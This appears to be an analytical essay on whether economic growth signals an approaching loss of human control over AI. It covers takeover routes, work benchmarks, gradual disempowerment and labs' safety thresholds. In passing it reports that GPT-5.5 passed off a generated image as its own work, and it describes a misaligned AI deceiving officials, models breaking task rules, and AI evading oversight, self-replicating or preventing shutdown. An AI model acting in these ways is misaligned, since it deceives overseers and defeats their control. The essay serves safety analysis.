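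Output may also respond weakly after firms have adopted AI. The economists Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which the tasks that people still do limit total output, much as slow steps limit overall speed under Amdahl's law. Automation speeds up growth in their model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher in 2060. A 4% gain over 14 years adds less than 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

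Control could meanwhile slip away by several routes that need no economic boom. Kokotajlo's list includes these:

- A single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run becomes the power behind a political faction. It is far too expensive to replace ordinary workers.
- AI takes over by political or military means faster than anyone could rebuild the economy. Hernán Cortés needed about two years to conquer Mexico.
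- A misaligned AI persuades officials that its safety training worked and that its critics are paranoid. Many respected people would probably be saying so already.
- A company or government that dismisses the risk uses AI tools to win the argument.
- Rival superpowers keep their best AI to themselves, so little of it reaches the market.
- Somebody uses AI to cause an existential catastrophe, which may be easier than making the world economy grow faster.
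- AI research tools improve so quickly that a far more dangerous generation exists by the time an earlier one has raised growth.

The essay's LessWrong version, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, adds a possibility described by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that red tape could keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around it. Growth in a country with strict rules might then look ordinary even when very little time was left before humans could lose control.

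Kokotajlo mostly lists possibilities without giving probabilities, and some of them overlap. He argues that because there are many, at least one might happen before growth picks up. He accepts that the point of no return could also come at the same time as faster growth or years after it, which would still make growth an unreliable guide.

### Objections and replies

Kokotajlo offers a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. Yet world output still seemed to be growing much as it had in antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850.

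A commenter objected that growth in the leading countries was already remarkable by then. Britain's population had been growing at about 0.14% a year. At that rate, a population would grow about 4,000-fold in 6,000 years, whereas the world's population grew perhaps 50-fold between 5000 BC and 1000 AD. Kokotajlo replied that the acceleration first became visible around 1700, by which time the point of no return had already passed. But he agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, and concluded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

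A more practical objection is that every proxy is imperfect, and output is at least concrete and easy to measure. Kokotajlo answers that defining the right thing vaguely is better than defining the wrong thing precisely. He would judge takeoff by conditions just before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures have given people a chance to learn, whether the public is alarmed, and whether many different projects have advanced AI. These conditions matter more than growth for keeping control, but honest observers could easily disagree about whether they hold.

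Another objection is that profitable uses of AI should appear before the point of no return, even if they don't move GDP, so people could watch the value of AI companies. Kokotajlo thinks this would be a significantly better signal than GDP. Share prices reflect what investors expect, so they can move years before output does. But they can also rise in a bubble, and they are weak evidence of whether anyone can control the products.

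The objection that seems hardest to answer is that there are far more ways for AI to be useful than to end human control, so some of the useful ones should come first. Kokotajlo replies that growth would speed up only after AI had automated an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. By then, he thinks, AI might well be able to bring about at least one point of no return.

The strength of Kokotajlo's reply depends on how many separate abilities each route to loss of control needs. Suppose there are ten routes and AI masters tasks in a random order. If each route needs one ability, there is a 97% chance that at least one route is open once AI can do 30% of tasks. If each needs four, the chance is 8%. These figures aren't forecasts, because AI doesn't master tasks in random order and related skills tend to improve together. But loss of control probably requires several abilities at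 once, which makes Kokotajlo's reply weaker than it first appears.

Christiano was not persuaded either. Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expects growth to accelerate first, because AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies. Firms could then deploy one generation widely in the months or years before a substantially better one appeared. The disagreement is about how long adoption takes, so data on AI use at work should help settle it.

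### Benchmarks and adoption in 2026

Benchmarks on paid work measure how well AI can do the work, while surveys of firms measure how much they use it. The broadest of these benchmarks, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of more than 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

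CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts' work quality* reports that when the GDPval benchmark launched in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert on 47% of tasks and GPT-5 did so on 38.8%. The top model later reached roughly 74%.

The newest scores come from different versions of the test, so they don't continue that series. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on OpenAI's internal successor test, which has longer assignments. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) uses an adapted version of GDPval with relative ratings, and it rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, equivalent to winning about 44% of direct comparisons. GPT-6 Astra beat Sol on two other tests of office work, but it took only about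 half as many steps as Sol on the GDPval tasks, so it may have put in less effort there.

The Remote Labor Index (Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test that consists of complete freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the 240 projects came from 358 freelancers. Half the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

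| Benchmark | Type of work | Best score at launch | Latest comparable best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Single documents, with the background supplied | 47% (September 2025) | About 74% |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPx | Long assignments in which the AI must find the facts | 12% (November 2026) | 12% |

Claude Fable 5 achieved the 15.8%, roughly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8. Some of the rise since launch came from a better setup. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that newer models worked with a second agent that criticised their drafts, and that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with a limit of $30 at launch.

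GDPx is an AI benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes one of its finance tasks, where the AI must search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% overall. Every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026). Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking work on cybersecurity and biology.

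None of these percentages measures how close AI is to Davidson's 20%. The Remote Labor Index leaves out physical work and work that involves talking to clients, and it doesn't weight its projects by their share of the economy. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained. High scores would therefore not show that AI could do a whole digital job.

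Adoption looks slower, at least among firms. Only 22% of US firms were using AI in July 2026 by the Census Bureau's measure, up from 18% eight months earlier. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of organisations reported any effect on profit, a share no higher than a year before. Among the population as a whole, generative AI reached nearly 53% within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

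Job losses are visible but small. Companies attributed more than 100,000 US job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, less than 0.1% of American jobs, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live*. The count misses cuts that firms made because of AI without saying so, and it may include cuts that firms blamed on AI but would have made anyway. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study of freelance work with the marketplace Upwork, found shifting demand and larger budgets for AI-related projects.

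### What the gap says about lag

The difference between the 74% and 22% figures can't be read as adoption lag, because one is a share of test tasks and the other a share of firms. The share of firms also counts a bakery that uses a chatbot for its newsletter the same as a bank that has automated its back office. Flat profits are ambiguous too, because competition may pass the gains on to customers. Stanford HAI estimates that US consumers gain $172 billion a year, much of which would not show up in GDP because many AI products are free.

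Some of the gap isn't lag. If AI can complete only 16% of freelance projects and 12% of long professional assignments, many firms may be right not to use it more. Lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a job and people giving it that job. If AI could do 16% of a marketplace's projects in July 2026, and clients gave it 16% of them in January 2029, the lag would be two and a half years. Nobody seems to have published data tracking both percentages over time, although a marketplace such as Upwork could probably produce it.

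Firms might even adopt AI before it can do the work well. The Center for AI Safety tested an AI judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had passed off an image from an image generator as a render of its own crude 3D model of a bathroom. A firm that let AI check AI's work could therefore automate jobs that AI was doing badly, and employment figures would then overstate what AI could do.

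The data show that profits and output are a poor measure of what AI can do. They also give some support to Kokotajlo's claim that dangerous abilities and profitable ones don't always occur together. The attack on Hugging Face took place in July 2026, when the best system still failed about 84% of freelance projects. Tamindir reports that when SemiAnalysis tested models that could do hardly any of its finance or legal work, they broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials. Neither the attack nor the rule-breaking amounts to a loss of control, but someone who judged the danger by AI's commercial usefulness would have expected less of both.

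### The case that economic change would come first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that people will see AI transform ordinary work well before it transforms science and technology. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?* describes a common story with the opposite order, in which an intelligence explosion comes before an industrial one.

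Formal research accounts for a small share of US productivity growth. Output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Private research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that, and public research brings the total to an estimated 0.4 points, or roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. The US economy also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so a company selling AI workers has a far bigger market outside research.

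The paper also argues that research is harder to automate than it looks. It examines 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that abstract reasoning alone is enough for only six. Of the five most important tasks, just one qualifies. The rest require work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing long studies. AI that could do all of this could also do most other jobs, so it should already have replaced a great many workers by the time it took over research.

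Even in AI research, where progress could speed up further progress, Erdil and Barnett expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to stop this feedback early. They calculate that a software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold if extra researchers could replace extra chips only about as easily as labour replaces machinery in US manufacturing. Further progress would require many more chips, and AI could speed up their production only by spreading through the industries that make and supply them.

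On this view, the effects of AI will be "diffuse and salient": spread across the economy and obvious to nearly everyone. Waves of automation will displace workers on a large scale before AI brings explosive growth, and public opinion will shift with them. Politicians who ignore AI today might then face voters who had lost their jobs to it. That would be a much better warning than GDP, because people notice redundancies long before statisticians agree that growth has changed. (Replacement on that scale could also erode human control by itself, in which case it would be part of the harm as well as a sign of it.)

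The argument about value is convincing, but it doesn't establish the order of events. A research programme could become dangerous while still a tiny fraction of the economy. If AI companies put ten million AI workers into their own laboratories instead of renting them out, employment elsewhere might hardly change. The argument about difficulty is weakest for AI research. Unlike medical scientists, who handle tissue and chemicals, AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, and their employers know better than anyone how to automate it.

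The evidence since then is mixed. METR found a speed-up in Anthropic's research, but nothing like it has appeared in the wider economy, which fits the idea that AI companies automate themselves first. However, Erdil and Barnett were writing about the point when AI takes over research completely, and Anthropic still needs its researchers. Their bottleneck argument remains untested because the supply of chips has kept growing.

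### What would favour each side

Kokotajlo would expect today's modest economic effects because adoption is slow, and Erdil and Barnett would expect them because AI can't yet do most jobs from start to finish. Both views fit the current evidence, but later observations should make it easier to tell which is right.

| What to watch | Would favour Kokotajlo | Would favour Erdil and Barnett |
|---|---|---|
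| Research at AI companies | AI does nearly all of it while most other jobs look much as before | Companies still need researchers after AI has replaced many bookkeepers and call-centre staff |
| The best models | Developers keep them in-house for long periods | Developers sell them quickly because ordinary work brings in the most money |
| Computing power | AI progress keeps accelerating when the supply of chips is flat | Progress slows soon after the supply of chips does |
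| Serious incidents | People nearly fail to regain control while growth and employment are normal | Incidents stay minor until AI has visibly disrupted work |

The event in the last row would be the clearest evidence for Kokotajlo's view, but nobody wants it to happen. The first row is a safer test and probably a more useful one. Researchers could track it by comparing the share of work that AI does alone at AI companies with the share it does alone in a few large office occupations, using the same definitions for both.

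An economic signal can be worth watching even if Kokotajlo is mostly right. To use invented numbers, suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that AI is close to being able to take control. It expects to see unusually fast growth in 40% of the cases where that is true and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. If growth speeds up, the government should raise its estimate to 67%, which would be a strong reason to act. If growth stays normal, it should lower its estimate only to 14%, which would be a very poor reason to relax.

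## Losing control gradually as people are replaced

Kokotajlo and his critics treat economic change as a possible warning of a later event in which people lose control. On another view, people may lose control without any such event, because AI gradually replaces them in the roles that gave institutions a reason to serve them. *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference, calls this gradual disempowerment. It is a form of passive loss of control.

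### Why institutions serve people

People influence institutions deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions can't work without them. A company needs staff and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders. An institution that treats these people badly enough loses some of the work, money or cooperation it needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by doing the work and thinking that people do now.

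In the economy, AI would replace workers first and later the managers who decide what to make. People without wages would have less to spend, so companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

AI would produce more and more of what people read and watch. Ideas that stopped people from working or feeding themselves have tended to die out because the groups that adopted them did badly. If machines did all the work, such ideas could spread without that check.

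The companies that run AI would pay most of the state's taxes, and AI would do most of its administration and policing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, describes the result as a state that AI governs effectively but without democratic participation.

People might try to use their influence in one area to protect it in another, for instance by voting for laws that preserve jobs. But companies that profit from replacing workers can lobby against those laws and pay for media that makes replacement look sensible. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts with culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, but research on whether these algorithms change votes is more mixed.

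### A state that no longer needs wages

A hypothetical country shows how a government's incentives could change. By 2045, AI does most of the work there. In both 2030 and 2045, ministers consider a health programme that would cost $6 billion a year and raise wages, and therefore revenue from taxes on wages, by 10%.

| | 2030 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on wages | $70 billion | $14 billion |
| Taxes on AI companies | $10 billion | $126 billion |
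| Other revenue | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Extra tax from the health programme | $7 billion | $1.4 billion |
| Programme's net effect on the budget | +$1 billion | −$4.6 billion |

In 2030 the programme pays for itself, so even ministers who don't care about people's health would approve it. In 2045 it loses money. The government could easily afford the net cost, which is only about 3% of revenue, but it no longer has a financial reason to fund the programme. It also has a new reason to please AI companies, because a threat by them to move abroad puts 79% of its revenue at risk, while wage earners provide 9%.

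*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a country to rentier states, which live on oil income instead of their citizens' labour. The paper overstates the comparison by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many citizens of the Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have little say in how they are governed, which arguably illustrates disempowerment better. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's dependence on its people's labour can't be the only thing that keeps it responsive. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, also doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, although he accepts the wider argument and knows of no good solution.

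The paper recommends taxing AI use before governments lose interest in their citizens. Such a tax could pay for benefits, but it would also make the state more dependent on AI for revenue.

### Why no AI has to resist, and why the threshold is hard to place

Every AI system in that country could be obedient, never evading its overseers or refusing to shut down. The companies bought AI because it was cheaper than staff, and any company that refused would have lost business to rivals. Officials used it because it answered letters faster. Nobody decided that citizens should matter less. The systems would have passed tests for deception or autonomous replication.

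Chin and colleagues explain that nobody is in a position to stop the process because humanity has no central authority and no explicit goals. Humanity can therefore lose control through a long series of local decisions to delegate to AI, many of them sensible on their own.

The same feature makes it hard to say when control is lost. In a hypothetical benefits office, AI drafts every decision and officials overturn 10% of them in 2030. By 2033 they overturn 2%, by 2036 they approve the drafts unread, and in 2040 the last official retires. One could argue that people stopped deciding who gets benefits in any of those years, or that they never stopped, because parliament can still change the rules.

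*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives some support to the last answer. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives, the rules and who is in charge. Permanent disempowerment therefore requires both that people have lost meaningful influence and that they have no realistic way to get it back. The paper represents influence as a number from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong influence), but acknowledges that scoring it requires judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. Two honest observers could therefore score the same country differently, for example at 0.3 and 0.7.

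The second condition is probably easier to investigate. The benefits office could try working without AI for a month. If it failed because nobody remembered how to assess a claim, parliament's power to change the rules would be much weaker than it appeared.

### Whether ownership and votes would be enough

Tom Davidson sets out the most detailed objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. He accepts that wages could disappear but points out that people would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income would go to those owners. If they do, competition among a rapidly growing number of copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Human owners would also have most of the money to spend on culture, so they could still shape culture by choosing what to consume.

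On this view, ownership would preserve human influence, but only a small fraction of people own much. Davidson therefore expects extreme concentration of power among people, which he considers a serious but separate risk. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

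Jan Kulveit replied that property rights feel secure in countries like Britain and the United States only because the state enforces them. If people live on dividends or benefits, they depend even more on a state that needs them less. Davidson answered that property already depends entirely on the state. Another reply, written on Kulveit's behalf, said the consequences of losing property would change, because someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses a pension may starve.

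Davidson suggests giving everyone capital, paid for by taxes on AI, and requiring them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. Politicians then wouldn't have to decide every year how much to pay people. But a later government could still change the law or seize the money.

Kulveit also doubts that formal rights guarantee real power. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. A commenter objected that British kings didn't lose power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and James II was overthrown. The example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing power, but it is poor evidence that power can be lost without anyone noticing or fighting back.

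Kulveit argues that people's preferences come largely from the culture they consume, so whoever produces most of that culture can change what people want. He cites anonymous social media accounts whose owners have hardly any money but influence some of the richest people in America. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. That may not help much if the owners are shareholders in companies competing to produce the most addictive material.

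### Whether AI could advise people on how to keep power

Davidson finds it especially hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies could lose power if alignment were solved. They could ask a truthful, superhuman AI adviser whether their plans would end in disaster. Only a few dozen people would have to cooperate, and AI could help them reach and enforce an agreement. He adds that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

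The replies raise several doubts:

- Leaders already have access to good advice, yet they regularly appoint bad advisers.
- An adviser has to be aligned with someone in particular. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI serves the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the country is on its way to dictatorship.
- Leaders might accept the loss knowingly. One of Kulveit's co-authors imagines a ruler who agrees to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let an AI take over. Rivals might have to make similar deals to keep up.
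- Even leaders who want to cooperate may disagree about how to share the benefits.

*Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* argues that millions of personal AI advisers, each loyal to a different user, may struggle to act together against companies and states. Each person could then become more capable even as people lose influence as a group. The essay concludes that, as well as advisers, people would need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

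Some of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit uses it to mean roughly that AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicting wishes tolerably well, and he thinks disempowerment could still happen with such AI. He agrees that it wouldn't happen if "aligned" meant that AI pursued what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument himself. In it, companies sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, and they eventually deceive themselves about how truthful their products are, so nobody hears the warning. He found this more convincing than he expected but still doubted that the market would suppress the truth so completely.

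### Whether people would adapt in time

A gradual loss of control gives people time to notice it. Davidson argues that people will understand disempowerment much better once it begins and could use advanced AI to respond. If the cause is mild misalignment, millions of AI researchers would have years to fix it. He therefore thinks that most work on gradual disempowerment can wait, unlike work on sudden takeovers. Human institutions have also adapted to large changes before, including the move from farms to factories.

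But during those earlier changes, rulers still needed something from people. Workers who won the vote or a shorter working day, for example, could threaten to strike. One participant in the discussion observes that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and attributes this to the citizens' economic value. If that is right, past adaptation is weak evidence about a future in which governments can do without human labour and workers might no longer be able to use strikes as a threat.

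*Why do we need social singularity?* raises a different objection, that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while a fifth of all work still required people, those people would keep some bargaining power, but the stall would not necessarily restore what others had already lost.

Davidson's argument that not everyone would lose power seems stronger than the replies to it. But his alternative would be little comfort to most people. If a few hundred owners and officials controlled the AI systems, nearly everyone would have lost control over their own future, even though humanity would not have lost control of AI in the strict sense.

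### What people could measure

Proponents suggest tracking labour's share of income, the share of important decisions that AI makes without human review, and the share of popular culture that AI produces. Only labour's share of income has a long official record.

American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) puts the share for the early 1950s at 65%. The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies shares of about 56.5% in 2017 and 53.9% in the third quarter of 2025.

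About 8.5 points of the 12-point fall since the early 1950s had happened by 2017, before modern chatbots existed. GDN Online attributes the long decline to forces such as weaker unions and globalisation. The drop of almost a point in the past year is fast by comparison, but one year of data isn't enough to tell whether AI caused it.

Labour's share also doesn't show who receives the rest. It could fall to zero in a country where everyone owned an equal part of the AI industry, and people there might keep a great deal of influence. Figures on who owns AI companies would help distinguish that country from one where a hundred people owned the industry. The share of government revenue that comes from wages would also help, and finance ministries could calculate it from their own records.

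Nobody seems to publish an economy-wide figure for decisions made without human review. The closest is Anthropic's index, which covers only the company's own research and showed no such decisions in August 2026. An economy-wide figure would miss officials who approve everything without reading it, so it would be more useful alongside the rate at which reviewers change or reject what AI proposes.

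Chatbot conversations could provide earlier evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations for signs of disempowerment, such as a distorted view of reality or value judgements that aren't really the user's own. Deferring to a chatbot doesn't count by itself, since a person can sensibly take good advice. The paper predicts that people will compete first with other people who use AI assistants, and only later with autonomous agents. People who refuse to delegate to AI could therefore start losing work long before AI could replace them on its own.

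Like GDP, these measures would be of little use against a sudden loss of control. But in a gradual loss, labour's falling share would be part of the damage, because people would be losing one of their main sources of influence. A government that saw the share drop to 40% would still need to find out who owned the machines and whether its own offices could run without those machines.

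## Thresholds in company policies and in law

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which they promise to take extra precautions. These thresholds cover misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and AI that could work against its developers or take over AI research. None covers a gradual loss of control, in which obedient systems replace people.

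### What the companies have promised

The table shows the thresholds closest to loss of control in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | What crosses it | How the company judges it | What it promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | AI that people rely on heavily could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a global catastrophe | Tests of ability and alignment | Regular public reports on the risk |
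| Anthropic: automated research | AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of AI | Mainly the measured rate of progress | Tighter security, logs of all important development work, outside review |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, High | AI helps every researcher as much as a good mid-career engineer would | Tests that an internal advisory group reviews | No deployment until it has reduced the risks enough |
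| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | AI is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, for several months | The same | Safeguards during development too |
| Google: stealth and situational awareness | Google can't rule out that the AI would significantly undermine human control | Early-warning tests | Periodic risk assessments, and more safeguards if needed |
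| Google: research acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Early-warning tests and Google's own rate of progress | A safety case (a written argument that the risk is acceptable) and stronger security |
| Google: research automation | AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same | A safety case and the strongest security of the three levels |

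The companies differ on whether crossing a threshold affects development. OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing a Critical model. Google requires them before it releases a model or uses it for risky internal work, such as automating AI research, but not before developing it further. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if rivals protect similar models no better.

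Google's stealth threshold comes closest to being an explicit threshold for loss of control. It developed from an approach that Google DeepMind (2025) introduced for detecting instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. A model crosses the threshold when this reasoning lets it discover useful facts about its situation and get around basic oversight. Google puts the threshold in a lower tier, for harm that is "significant but not severe". That seems odd for AI that might undermine human control, although Google may only mean that misalignment risks could begin at that point.

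In 2025, OpenAI put concealing abilities, evading safeguards, self-replication and preventing shutdown into "research" categories, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). It studies these abilities but has not set High or Critical levels for them, even though they have more to do with escaping control than most of the abilities it tracks.

OpenAI's framework is also out of date by the company's own account. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new procedures that require one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out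 of the test environment. These changes don't replace the definitions in the table.

### How Anthropic's definition moved

Anthropic has changed its thresholds for autonomous AI several times since 2023:

- **2023:** The first policy had a threshold for autonomous replication, which would automatically trigger stronger safeguards.
- **October 2024:** Anthropic reduced this to a checkpoint that would prompt more testing. It had decided that replication, at the level it first chose, did not justify the stronger safeguards. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development.
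- **March 2025:** It split the new threshold in two. AI would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up progress.
- **February 2026:** It rewrote the whole policy. The new test for research was whether AI could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- **April 2026:** It clarified that the doubling applied to progress in AI capabilities and not to the productivity of researchers.
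- **July 2026:** It decided that a doubling must show up in the overall pace of progress. AI that merely made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not count.

Anthropic dropped the entry-level threshold just as it was becoming difficult to apply. On 10 February 2026, the company concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. The rewritten policy took effect two weeks later. The separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings still covers some of the concern behind the old one.

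The April clarification also made a large difference. Anthropic's staff have since reported a twelvefold gain in productivity. This report is weak evidence, but if the test had been about productivity, it could have made it hard to argue that the company had not met the test.

Doubling the rate of progress is a demanding threshold because AI progress compounds. Anthropic gives the example of a ninefold yearly gain from more chips and better algorithms combined. At twice that rate, two years of progress would happen in one, for a gain of 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

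### Whether progress has doubled

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's safety documentation for a model it launched in September 2026, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi. That minimum is below a doubling but does not rule one out. The other estimates, 1.7 times from Anthropic and 1.9 times from METR, were closer to a doubling.

METR's figure is close enough to 2 that the method of calculation could decide the result of Anthropic's test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. The test also counts a doubling that Anthropic *expects*, so a measured 1.9 could be enough if Anthropic thought the pace was still rising. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

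METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) looked at the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on the company's status under its policy, according to ETV Bharat.

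Anthropic must also judge whether AI plausibly caused a substantial part of any doubling. A hypothetical company shows why this is difficult. Its models used to gain 10 points a year on a capability index, and they now gain 20. Meanwhile, the company hired more researchers, which alone would have raised the rate by 25%, and gave everyone AI agents, which alone would have raised it by 60%. Together these effects double the rate (1.25 × 1.6 = 2).

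| Points gained per year | Without agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Original staff | 10 | 16 |
| Larger staff | 12.5 | 20 |

If today's company lost its agents, its rate would fall by 7.5 points, from 20 to 12.5, so AI seems to explain 75% of the 10-point increase. If the original company had been given the agents first, its rate would have risen by 6 points, from 10 to 16, so AI seems to explain 60%. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because agents add more when there are more researchers to use them. The company observes only the 10 and the 20, and has to estimate the other two rates from interviews, surveys and records of how staff work.

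Either share would probably satisfy Anthropic's wording, as would METR's figure of 80% for Anthropic itself. However, Lorica notes that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

The choice of baseline may matter more. Anthropic compares current progress with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed much. If the hypothetical company had once gained 12 points a year over three generations, its current rate of 20 would be only 1.67 times as fast, and it would not have crossed the threshold.

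The July revision also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose the supply of chips grows more slowly, so that progress without AI would fall from 10 points a year to 5, but AI agents double it back to 10. The company would lose half its progress if it switched the agents off, yet it would not meet the threshold. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady pace might just continue. That makes sense for predicting an intelligence explosion, but it is less suitable for testing whether people can still oversee the research, because they could depend just as heavily on AI when progress is steady.

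### What happened when OpenAI declared a crossing

OpenAI has applied its highest level, Critical, to one model, for cybersecurity rather than self-improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached this threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

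Some outsiders thought OpenAI had crossed this line earlier. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the attack did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert suggested that Critical might require a more serious kind of flaw, such as one giving deep control over a computer's operating system. At the time, OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. The definition leaves a lot to the company's judgement if experts can't agree whether a real attack meets it.

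In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. It delayed parts of the model's development, trained the model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and at first gave only selected testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities.

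The threshold had consequences, including a delay that presumably cost OpenAI money. But OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to release in about four weeks, and it decided for itself that the model had reached the threshold and that the safeguards were good enough. The restrictions on customers also do little to prevent loss of control, since they don't limit what the model could do on OpenAI's own network. Safeguards during development matter much more for that. OpenAI later showed that it was willing to hold a model back for longer, when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

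### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models.

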